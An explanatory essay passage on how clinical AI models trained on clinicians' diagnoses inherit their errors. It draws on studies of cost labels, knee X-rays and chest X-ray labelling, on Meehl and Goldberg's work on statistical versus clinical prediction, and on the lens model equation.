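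$$\text{AUROC against diagnoses} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{60}{100} + \tfrac{760}{900}\right) \approx 0.72$$

Only 20 of the 100 patients with the disease have the sign, and 720 of the 900 healthy patients lack it.

$$\text{AUROC against disease} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{20}{100} + \tfrac{720}{900}\right) = 0.50$$

If the clinic used the model to pick 200 patients for further tests, it would find 20 cases, about as many as it would by picking patients at random. Yet an AUROC of 0.72 for a single input would encourage many developers.

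Some other common checks would also miss the problem. The model is well calibrated to the diagnoses, since 30 percent of patients with a score of 30 percent receive one. The number of diagnoses also matches the number of cases, because the 40 extra diagnoses among patients with the sign offset the 40 missing ones among the rest. In the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, the economist David Autor (2025) describes the same possibility mathematically for racial groups, noting that a label can be correct on average and still be too low for one group and too high for another.

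The clinicians may be much better at diagnosis than the model trained on their diagnoses. Suppose their 60 diagnoses among patients with the sign include all 20 true cases, and their 40 diagnoses among the other patients are all correct. They would have found 60 of the 100 cases with only 40 false alarms, perhaps because they noticed things in the examination that were not recorded. Their diagnoses would have an AUROC of about 0.78 against the disease. The model's AUROC would still be 0.50, because it can reproduce only the mistaken part of their reasoning from its input. Richer inputs would let it learn some of the rest of their reasoning, but a model that predicts their diagnoses well would still use the sign.

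Random error affects the same test in the opposite way. Suppose that at another clinic a different sign is valid, and the disease really is present in 30 percent of patients with it and 5 percent of those without. The clinicians there have no false beliefs, but one diagnosis in ten flips by chance. They record the disease in 34 percent of patients with the sign and 14 percent of the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the sign, a model based on it has an AUROC of 0.72 against the disease, but only 0.61 against the diagnoses:

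$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{68}{180} + \tfrac{688}{820}\right) \approx 0.61$$

The useful model scores 0.61 and the worthless one 0.72 when both are tested against clinicians' diagnoses, so a hospital that chose between them by these scores would buy the worthless one.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment proposed by Chouldechova and colleagues. A developer imagines a model that predicts the label with perfect accuracy and asks what concerns would remain. In the first clinic, this model would give the diagnosis to exactly the patients the clinicians diagnosed, including 30 percent of those with the sign. It would have an AUROC of 1 against the diagnoses and would fully reproduce the clinicians' invalid association.

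Validation therefore needs some labels that the belief could not have affected, but not necessarily many. If the first clinic gave an accurate test for the disease to 200 patients chosen at random, about 40 of them would have the sign. The difference in disease rates between patients with and without the sign would usually be within about 10 percentage points of zero, which is enough to rule out the 25-point difference that the model had learned. The patients must be chosen at random because, if clinicians chose whom to test, their belief in the sign could influence the results again.

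### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known study of label choice in medicine examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for programs offering dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to people with complex health problems. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the risk scores that one of these algorithms had given to primary care patients at a large academic hospital, and compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White.

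Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

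The cause was the label, the next year's medical costs, which the algorithm predicted about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year, according to figures from the study that Autor reproduces. Testing the algorithm against costs would have revealed little wrong with it, much as testing the model of the 1,000 patients against diagnoses reveals nothing wrong.

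Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different labels: total costs, avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The models differed most in predicting total costs. The 3 percent of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5 percent of spending, compared with 12.1 percent for the worst-performing model. Despite these similar results, the choice of label can determine who gets help.

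The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the existing inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. This is strong evidence that the cost label had caused most of the disparity.

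The study by Obermeyer and colleagues is weaker evidence about inherited clinical beliefs. The cost label reflected unequal access to care, not a mistaken belief that some sign indicates some disease. All the patients were insured, so the reasons for the spending gap between Black and white patients are not obvious. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several, including transport, competing demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system, and differences in how physicians perceive Black patients' pain tolerance. Beliefs about pain tolerance could distort care, but the study did not measure how much of the gap they explain. The study therefore shows how a systematic error in a label passes into a model and goes undetected in ordinary testing, as errors from invalid diagnostic beliefs would.

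### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

Research on knee osteoarthritis addresses more directly what clinicians overlook. Radiologists usually rate the severity of this disease from an X-ray on a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Black patients report considerably more knee pain than other patients, even those with the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade doesn't reflect.

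To test this, researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295. In the test group, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. The gap was still 9.7 points after adjusting for radiologists' grades, but it fell to 6.1 after adjusting for the network's predictions. The grades explained 9 percent of the gap, and the network's predictions explained 43 percent.

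The X-rays apparently contained information about pain that the grades left out, much as seeing a monster in the fourth Rorschach inkblot is a valid sign that clinicians neglect. Training a network to reproduce the grades would have done little to make it learn this information. The network also did worse when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set. It then reduced the unexplained gap only 2.3 times as much as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse training sets of the same size.

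However, the neglect may not come from radiologists' mistaken beliefs. Researchers developed the grading scale decades ago in white British populations, and a radiologist can apply it correctly and still leave out a feature that causes pain. The scale also measures structural damage, which is worth knowing even if it predicts pain poorly. The researchers who studied the network could not tell which features of the knee it used, so they did not identify a neglected sign that radiologists could learn to look for.

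Pain scores are also subjective, since mood, sleep and expectations affect how people rate their pain. But the network's only input was the X-ray, so rating errors unrelated to the image would mainly make its predictions less accurate. Its predictions were not very accurate, explaining 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grades. A more serious possibility is that the network detected patients' race or income from the image and predicted more pain for some groups. The researchers found that the network still predicted pain after they accounted for race and socioeconomic status, and that it did so better than the grades within each group.

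### Missed strokes, chest X-rays and risk scores

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) anticipated much of this work in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* They argue that health data are unusual because they measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on such data can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgment.

Even the record of a physical event such as a stroke depends partly on judgment. For a stroke to appear in a hospital's records, the patient has to go to the hospital, a clinician has to suspect a stroke and usually order a scan, and someone has to enter the diagnosis. A model trained on recorded strokes therefore learns a mixture of who has strokes, who seeks care and whom doctors test. If doctors suspect stroke less often in young patients, the records will understate young patients' risk, and so will the model.

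Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, found that strokes in Florida were about twice as likely to go undetected in Black patients as in others, mostly because physicians tested Black patients less often. They could establish this because later information often reveals a stroke that the first doctor missed. A label based on that later information is closer to an outcome label than the original diagnosis is.

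The more common such misses are, the more they would mislead a model. If doctors missed 5 percent of strokes in one group and 10 percent in the other, the recorded rate in the second group would be only about 5 percent too low relative to the first. If they missed 20 and 40 percent, it would be 25 percent too low. The finding concerns decisions about whom to test. Those decisions may stem from a false belief about who has strokes, but they could have other causes, such as crowded emergency departments or how patients describe their symptoms.

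Software that turns clinicians' judgments into labels can add its own errors. Large public collections of chest X-rays get their labels from programs that process radiologists' written reports. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 reports from one of these collections that the program had labelled "No Finding", meaning that the X-ray showed no disease. The radiologist agreed with the label only 64.1 percent of the time. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those between 18 and 40. Models trained on this collection also performed worst in the oldest patients. Poor labels may be part of the reason, although older patients' X-rays may simply be harder to interpret.

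This study does not directly test inherited beliefs either. The radiologist read the reports without seeing the images, so the 64.1 percent measures how accurately the program interpreted the reports, not whether the original radiologists were right. Zhang and colleagues point out that a better program would not remove any bias in the radiologists' own conclusions. The study does show that even a simple text-reading program can make errors that vary systematically between groups of patients, so mistakes in a large data set cannot be assumed to be random.

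The researchers also tested nine training methods, including several designed to make a model fairer to different groups. None did better for the worst-served group than balancing the groups in the training data. Methods that equalized error rates did so by making the model worse for everyone. Such methods generally treat the labels as correct, so they are poorly suited to fixing labeling errors.

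More recently, researchers have compared labels in the training of language models. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a set of problems in which a model reads a patient description and computes a medical risk score. The benchmark's developers had created the answer key by using OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts and scripts to calculate the scores. Ye and colleagues had a newer model recompute each answer five times, with access to web search and a calculator, and kept the answers on which at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27 percent of the original test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the description.

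Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 problems on which the original and recomputed labels disagreed strongly. The recomputed labels matched the physicians' answers 74 percent of the time, and the original labels matched 20 percent of the time. Because these were the most disputed problems, the figures greatly overstate how often the original labels were wrong overall. In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model on the original labels and another on the recomputed labels, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the recomputed labels scored 13.5 percentage points higher on problems that physicians had answered.

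This is good evidence that reinforcement learning carries label errors into language models, and the design isolates the effect of the labels better than most. But the errors came from an AI system and some scripts rather than clinicians' beliefs, and the correct answers came from physicians applying published formulas rather than from what later happened to patients. Ye and colleagues also found that the faulty labels made leading models look 16 to 23 points less accurate than they were, whereas the faulty diagnoses in the 1,000-patient example made a worthless model look good. A model loses points for correct answers where the answer key is wrong, but if it was trained on the same mistakes, it can gain points for repeating them.

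### Whether outcomes are any better

Outcomes can be biased measures too, so replacing a doctor's opinion with a patient's complaint or a hospital bill may only exchange one bias for another. In the cost study, the source of the problem was cost, which is an outcome in the sense that it records something that happened. Even the measure of illness that Obermeyer and colleagues preferred relied partly on diagnosis codes. If Black patients see doctors less often, some of their conditions may never get a code, and the study would have underestimated how much sicker they were. The researchers partly addressed this by also looking at measurements. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar, neither of which depends on how a doctor interprets a symptom. But laboratory values exist only for patients who were tested.

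The objection shows that an outcome label is not automatically valid, but some labels are still better than others for finding inherited beliefs. A label that is sometimes wrong can still be used to test a belief about a sign, as long as its errors do not depend on the sign. Suppose the blood test for zinc deficiency gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and 10 percent of patients have the deficiency, whether or not they have flecks on their nails. The test would find the deficiency in 18 percent of both groups. That rate is too high, but because it is the same in both groups, the test would correctly show that the flecks do not help diagnose the deficiency. The physician's own diagnoses could not show this, since they depend on the flecks.

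Whether patients' reports meet the same requirement depends on how they are collected. A model trained on the symptoms that arthritis patients reported in Redelmeier and Tversky's study would have found no link to the weather, but one trained on the same patients' answers to the question "What makes your pain worse?" would have learned their mistaken belief that the weather affected their pain.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend outcome cross-validation, in which a developer trains a model on one label and tests it against several others that should also reflect the condition. Zhang and colleagues similarly tested their chest X-ray models against death in hospital and length of stay. Unsurprisingly, the models performed much worse against these outcomes than against their training labels. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a clear X-ray, the rate of long stays differed by age,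 but the researchers could not tell whether this came from errors in the X-ray labels or from differences in how hospitals care for older people. Agreement between labels can also mislead if they share a source of error. For example, costs, diagnosis codes and laboratory results all underrepresent patients who rarely see a doctor.

The labels that depend least on opinion may also be the least relevant. Death is the clearest outcome in a medical record, but very few people die of asthma, so a model that predicted deaths among people who wheeze would not help much in identifying which of them have asthma. Breathing tests would be much more informative, but ordinary records contain them mainly for patients whose doctors already suspected a lung problem.

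## Statistical formulas, clinicians, and models that copy clinicians

Psychologists were comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas long before hospitals had electronic records, and the formulas usually did as well or better. Researchers built most of these formulas from people's outcomes. In a smaller line of research, they built formulas from clinicians' judgments instead. Those formulas also tended to beat the clinicians they came from, but by much less, and mainly because they avoided the errors clinicians make when tired or distracted.

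### Formulas built from outcomes

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula using the same information. In one example, the prediction was whether a parolee would stay out of jail. Researchers make such a formula by giving weight to the facts that went with each outcome in past cases, then test it on other cases. Clinicians did not beat the formula in any of the studies, even though many of the formulas were not the best possible.

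In 1966 Jack Sawyer looked at studies in which clinicians had information that the formula couldn't use, such as an interview, and found no evidence that they did better than the formula. In one early psychiatric study, an equation did much better than the psychiatric staff even though its inputs were vague impressions of the sort that psychiatrists routinely form. Clinicians may therefore be reasonably good at noticing things but worse at combining what they notice.

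By 1989, when Meehl reviewed the subject again with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, there were nearly 100 comparisons, with the same result. The three reviewers called a statistical method "actuarial" only if its conclusions rested solely on empirically established relationships between the data and the condition or event of interest. A formula that reproduces a doctor's opinions does not meet this definition.

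*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest of these reviews, combined 136 studies of human health and behavior and found mechanical prediction about 10 percent more accurate on average. Mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did better in no more than 5 percent, according to Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The two methods therefore performed about equally well in about half of the studies or more. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reached a similar result for mental health practitioners, using 67 studies spanning 56 years. In their most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate, and the advantage varied with the type of prediction and the type of formula.

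Neither average comes purely from formulas fitted to later events. Both reviews include diagnoses as well as forecasts, and studies often check the diagnoses against another clinician's conclusion. "Mechanical" also refers only to how a method combines information, whatever the source of its weights, so a program that imitated an expert would count as mechanical.

In general medicine, the gap between formulas and clinicians may be smaller. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that differences between clinicians' judgment and rules for diagnosing a particular disease probably come from different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A rule with a lower threshold misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms, and the better threshold depends on the disease.

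### Whether clinical AI inherits the advantage

A clinical AI model can predict worse than clinicians, even though it is an enormous formula and formulas predicted better than clinicians in these results. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, the clinicians could tell sick patients from healthy ones fairly well, but the model trained on their diagnoses could not.

A formula can beat a clinician for two reasons. It always gives the same answer to the same information, which people do not. And if researchers fitted it to outcomes, its weights reflect how much each sign matters for predicting those outcomes. A model trained on clinicians' diagnoses or test orders is also consistent, but its weights reflect how much each sign mattered to the clinicians. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes calls a linear model "proper" only if its weights are the best ones for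 predicting the criterion of interest. A model trained to reproduce clinicians' judgments is generally not proper in this sense, unless the clinicians happened to weight everything correctly.

Researchers sometimes blur this difference. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) use "bootstrapping" to mean replacing a human judge with a model, and credit Meehl's book with demonstrating its success. But the models they test are copies of judges, whereas Meehl mainly compared clinicians with formulas fitted to outcomes.

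The argument is stronger for a model trained on outcomes, such as the version of Lang1 that predicts death in hospital. But a high AUROC alone does not show that physicians would have done worse. The older researchers could compare the two because they had clinicians and formulas predict the same cases.

If the criterion is the recorded diagnosis, the clinician who made it is right by definition, and a model can at best match that clinician. A claim that a model outperforms clinicians by this criterion must refer to other clinicians, who may have had less information.

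### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Sometimes the outcomes needed to fit a formula are unavailable. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who estimates from a telephone interview how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist learns only occasionally what happened to a caller. Goldberg asked whether anyone could improve the predictions without those outcomes.

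The proposed solution was a model of the judge, a statistical model trained to reproduce a clinician's judgments. The clinician rates many patients from a fixed set of measurements. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce those ratings, and the resulting equation rates new patients in the clinician's place. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes this as translating an expert's rules into a quantitative model. The method requires no information about whether the expert was right.

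A model that copies a clinician could be more accurate than the clinician because people are inconsistent. Goldberg mentions boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction as causes. According to a Brunswik Society (2025) introduction to this research, how inconsistent people are varies from person to person and depends partly on how uncertain the task is. This random variation can only make a clinician less accurate, and the model's equation leaves it out.

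Goldberg tested the idea on data that Meehl had collected for a task that did have a criterion. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had looked at the MMPI profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics and rated each from least to most psychotic. The criterion was each patient's recorded diagnosis, either psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist from the 11 scale scores in the profile, then correlated the psychologists' and the models' ratings with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

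| Source of the rating | Correlation with recorded diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula for these patients | 0.46 |
| Simple actuarial formula | 0.44 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The models beat 25 of the 29 psychologists they copied. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still won 72 percent of the comparisons, so their advantage did not come from testing them on the same cases he had used to build them.

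The result is striking, partly because experts at the time believed that reading an MMPI profile required attention to complicated patterns that a weighted sum would miss. But the gain from copying was only 0.03, while the simple actuarial formula, which adds three of the scores and subtracts two, gained 0.16 over the typical psychologist. Most of the available improvement came from better weights.

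### The lens model equation

An equation from the same literature separates the errors that copying clinicians removes from those it keeps. It comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person judges the world through imperfect cues. In medicine, these cues would be signs, symptoms and test results.

Let $Y_e$ be the patient's true condition and $Y_s$ the clinician's judgment, both scaled to have a variance of 1. A linear regression on the same cues splits each of them into a part that the cues predict, marked with a hat, and a remainder, $\varepsilon$. If these parts are also scaled to a variance of 1, then:

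$$Y_e = R_e\,\hat{Y}_e + \sqrt{1-R_e^2}\;\varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = R_s\,\hat{Y}_s + \sqrt{1-R_s^2}\;\varepsilon_s$$

Regression leaves remainders that have no linear relationship with the cues. When one works out the correlation between $Y_e$ and $Y_s$, the cross terms therefore vanish and two products are left:

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

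- $r$ is the clinician's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the patients' true conditions.
- $R_e$ is how well the best linear formula predicts the condition from the cues. It is the limit for any linear model that uses only those cues.
- $R_s$ is how well a linear formula predicts the clinician's judgments. Researchers usually read it as consistency, although it also falls if the clinician consistently follows a nonlinear rule.
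- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It is 1 if the clinician's weights match the best weights, apart from an overall scale.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the clinician makes good use of something that the linear formulas miss, such as an unrecorded observation or a real interaction between two signs.

A model that copies the clinician applies the clinician's weights with perfect consistency and has no remainder, so its accuracy is $G \times R_e$. A model fitted to outcomes has the best weights, so its accuracy is $R_e$.

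Suppose $G$ is 0.8, $R_e$ is 0.6 and $R_s$ is 0.7. If $C$ is zero, the clinician's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Raising $C$ to 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.17.

| | $C = 0$ | $C = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Copy of the clinician | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Model fitted to outcomes | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When $C$ is zero, copying the clinician raises accuracy from 0.34 to 0.48 by removing the noise. The copy keeps all of the clinician's systematic error, which accounts for the remaining gap to 0.60. When $C$ exceeds about 0.25 in this example, as it does at 0.3, the clinician is more accurate than the copy because the clinician has enough information that the model lacks.

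A worthless sign can easily bring $G$ down to 0.8. Imagine two uncorrelated signs on the same scale, only one of which has anything to do with the disease. If the clinician gives the valid sign a weight of 4 and the worthless one a weight of 3, the correlation between the clinician's formula and the best one is

$$G = \frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2}} = 0.8$$

Neglecting a valid sign has a similar effect. If two uncorrelated signs are equally useful and the clinician uses only one, $G$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors use too simple a model of risk when they decide whom to test, which would also lower $G$. Of the four faults described earlier, copying clinicians removes only random inconsistency.

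The equation assumes linear models, but modern clinical AI is not linear. A neural network can learn many of the patterns that a regression would leave in the remainder, so a network that copies clinicians may keep more of their real skill. But it can learn their mistaken patterns just as well. If a physician trusts white flecks only in patients under 40, a flexible enough model will learn to do the same. No model can directly use an observation that nobody recorded.

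### How much copying helps

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that copying improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Camerer thought one could therefore apply it "blindly" where no criterion was available. That is reasonable advice for the suicide prevention center, which has nothing better to use. But the copy will probably be only a little better than the clinician, so it will also be nearly worthless if the clinician's judgments are.

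*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. On average, judges had an accuracy of 0.55 and models that copied them 0.64. The best linear formulas averaged 0.79 ($R_e$), so copying closed less than half of the gap between them and the judges. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

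These averages probably overstate how well both judges and the models that copy them would perform in medicine. Karelaia and Hogarth took 208 of the tasks from laboratory experiments. Many of these had only two or three cues, and the judges often had a chance to practice. The average $G$ was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. A patient's record can contain hundreds of cues that might matter, although nobody knows whether $G$ keeps falling as the number of cues grows.

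Karelaia and Hogarth's results on expertise are more worrying for models trained on specialists' judgments. After allowing for differences between the tasks, they found that experts were more consistent than novices but did not weight the cues any better. A model that copies an expert therefore has less noise to remove, and it keeps systematic errors that may be as large as a novice's. People did not improve when they learned only how each case turned out. They learned best when they were told how the cues were related to the outcome.

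Kaufmann and Wittmann stayed closer to real practice by leaving out studies in which judges received feedback or training, which left 35 studies with 52 tasks. Models that copied the judges did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. In the 14 medical tasks, which included some psychological testing, the average gain was zero, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.12.

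Results vary quite a bit across the medical studies. Nine nuclear medicine physicians estimated the probability of coronary artery disease from patient profiles, and the models that copied them scored 0.07 higher than they did when judged by angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and the models that copied them predicted survival very slightly worse than they did. Ten clinicians estimated people's IQ from Rorschach results, and the models that copied them did much worse than the clinicians.

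However, Kaufmann and Wittmann also tried to correct for measurement error and other statistical problems in a subset of the studies. This increased the overall gain to 0.23 and the medical gain to 0.35, so their conclusion about copying is more positive than the uncorrected figures suggest. The corrected estimates are useful for theories of judgment but less useful for deciding whether to deploy a model, because the model will have to work with measurements that contain error.

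There is another reason not to read much into the success of a model that copies a clinician. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that even linear models with randomly chosen weights could predict well, provided each weight pointed in the right direction. Much of a formula's benefit evidently comes from adding up relevant information the same way every time. A copy can therefore beat a clinician whose weights are poor, but it can't correct a weight when the clinician has its direction wrong.

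### When the criterion is also a diagnosis

Goldberg judged the psychologists by the patients' recorded diagnoses, which are judgment labels. The comparison still makes sense because the psychologists saw only an MMPI profile, while the diagnosticians presumably knew much more about the patients. But some diagnosticians may also have looked at the MMPI. If they read it the way the psychologists did, the two groups would agree even where both were wrong.

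Goldberg's data give some idea of how much this matters. He marks three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", which in this kind of research normally means the predictor had not influenced the criterion. The figures below are simple averages of his results for the typical psychologist and the actuarial formula.

| | Three uncontaminated samples | Four other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist's correlation with diagnosis | 0.17 | 0.33 |
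| Match between psychologist's weights and best weights ($G$) | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Copy's correlation with diagnosis | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Actuarial formula's correlation with diagnosis | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The psychologists and the models that copied them were about half as accurate in the uncontaminated samples as in the other four, while the formula's accuracy fell much less. One would expect this if the psychologists had scored higher in the other four samples partly because they shared the diagnosticians' beliefs about the test. It is far from proof, since the hospitals had different patients and the smallest sample contained only 42 people. In the largest uncontaminated sample, the typical psychologist was more accurate than the model (0.20 versus 0.13).

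If the explanation is right, a clinical AI model tested against other doctors' diagnoses could get the same undeserved credit. In one study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the criterion was a single other physician's judgment. The models that copied the 13 physicians gained 0.08 on this criterion, which means they agreed more closely with that one physician but were not necessarily more accurate.

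### Averaging many clinicians

A model that copies a clinician removes noise from the clinician's judgments, and so does averaging the judgments of several clinicians. In Goldberg's data, the average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. A model that copied the average did no better than the average itself, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. The components of the lens equation support this explanation. Averaging raised $R_s$, which measures consistency, from 0.77 to 0.89, but raised $G$, which measures how good the weights are, only from 0.68 to 0.72.

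That is because averaging cancels errors only if they differ from person to person. Suppose each clinician's rating is the sum of the patient's true condition, an error that all the clinicians share, and an error of the clinician's own. If the true condition has a variance of 1, the shared error a variance of $s$ and the individual error a variance of $u$, and the three are unrelated, the average of $n$ clinicians has an accuracy of

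$$r_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s + u/n}}$$

With $s$ at 0.5 and $u$ at 1.5, one clinician's judgment has an accuracy of 0.58, the average of ten clinicians' judgments has 0.78, and the average of a hundred has 0.81. Adding more clinicians cannot raise accuracy above 0.82. Individual error here includes fixed personal beliefs as well as bad days, so averaging across clinicians can reduce the error from those beliefs, while copying a single clinician cannot.

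Suppose ten physicians see similar patients, and one of them believes that flecks on the fingernails indicate zinc deficiency, so he diagnoses it 20 percentage points more often when they are present. In the ten physicians' combined records, the difference is only 2 points. If all ten share the belief, the difference is the full 20 points. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about some of the information, a model of their decisions will weight it wrongly too.

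The illusory correlations that the Chapmans studied look like shared errors, since clinicians and untrained students reported the same ones. Averaging across clinicians should remove most of the effect of a habit that one physician picked up from a few memorable patients, but very little of the effect of beliefs that come from the ordinary meanings of words or from a textbook that everyone read.

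Goldberg considered pooled judgments inefficient because every clinician had to rate every patient. A model trained on a hospital's records from several hundred physicians does some of this averaging automatically. It learns roughly what the average physician would conclude about patients with similar records, even though each patient saw only one or two of those physicians. The benefit shrinks if the model can identify the physician, for example from the style of a note or the name of a clinic. It can then predict each physician's diagnoses more accurately by learning that physician's errors. This would improve its score when tested against physicians' diagnoses in held-out records, but make it worse at recognizing disease.

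Researchers who want cleaner labels often have several experts read each case and take the majority opinion. This works well against isolated mistakes, but it can amplify a mistake that most of the experts share. If six of ten physicians diagnosed zinc deficiency in every patient with flecks and the other four never did, 60 percent of the individual diagnoses for those patients would be zinc deficiency, but the majority label would be zinc deficiency for all of them.

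### Models that outperform their teachers

Machine-learning researchers have more recently studied the same effect under other names. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the moves of chess players rated no higher than 1,000, a weak amateur level. The model played at a level of about 1,500 when they made it choose its most probable move nearly every time, which amounts to taking a majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than the move any one of them makes. When the training games came from players rated up to 1,500, the model did not outplay them, apparently because their play was less varied.

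The chess result depends on the players making different mistakes, much as the gain from pooling Goldberg's psychologists did. If every weak player had learned the same bad opening, that opening would be the most probable one. The chess researchers could also rate the model's play instead of measuring how well it predicted human moves. Clinical developers who can test only against clinicians' diagnoses have no comparable measure.

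A model can also outperform its teachers if it has already learned something they haven't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, many of which were wrong. GPT-4 still outperformed the weaker model on a range of language tasks, because it had gained much of the relevant ability in pretraining and the answers only had to show it what the task was. The researchers warned that a strong model can instead learn to imitate its teacher's errors, especially if they are easy to predict.

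The errors a clinician makes by trusting an invalid sign are very easy to predict, because they occur whenever the sign does. But a general language model has been trained on far more medical text than any one hospital's records contain. If physicians at one hospital diagnosed zinc deficiency from fingernails and the medical literature did not support them, a model fine-tuned on a modest number of their records might still make better estimates than they do. It would be less likely to correct a belief that also appears in textbooks.

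## How doctors' testing decisions compare with patients' outcomes

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examines how emergency room doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. It is the closest measurement of how much weight doctors give a sign when they have a patient in front of them. The Chapmans' and Goldberg's studies don't show this, because the Chapmans asked clinicians what they believed and Goldberg's psychologists rated profiles on paper.

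### Testing for a heart attack

In the study, a heart attack means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into those arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. The cardiologist can usually open the blockage in the same session with a stent, a metal tube. Doctors sometimes start with a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder. Either test costs thousands of dollars or more, and catheterization carries a small risk of stroke.

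The data cover 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to the emergency room of a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of the tests after 2.9 percent of visits, and 14.6 percent of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result. The emergency doctor orders the test, but a cardiologist decides on treatment, largely from the X-ray. So an emergency doctor's belief about a symptom affects who gets tested but has little chance to change the result.

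Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on these results, using 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived: demographics, past diagnoses and procedures, laboratory results, vital signs, and the main symptom recorded at triage. They evaluated it on patients kept out of training. Among those who were tested, 1.1 percent of the fifth with the lowest predicted risk had a positive result, compared with 42.9 percent of the fifth with the highest. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved in the lowest fifth and about $46,000 in the highest.

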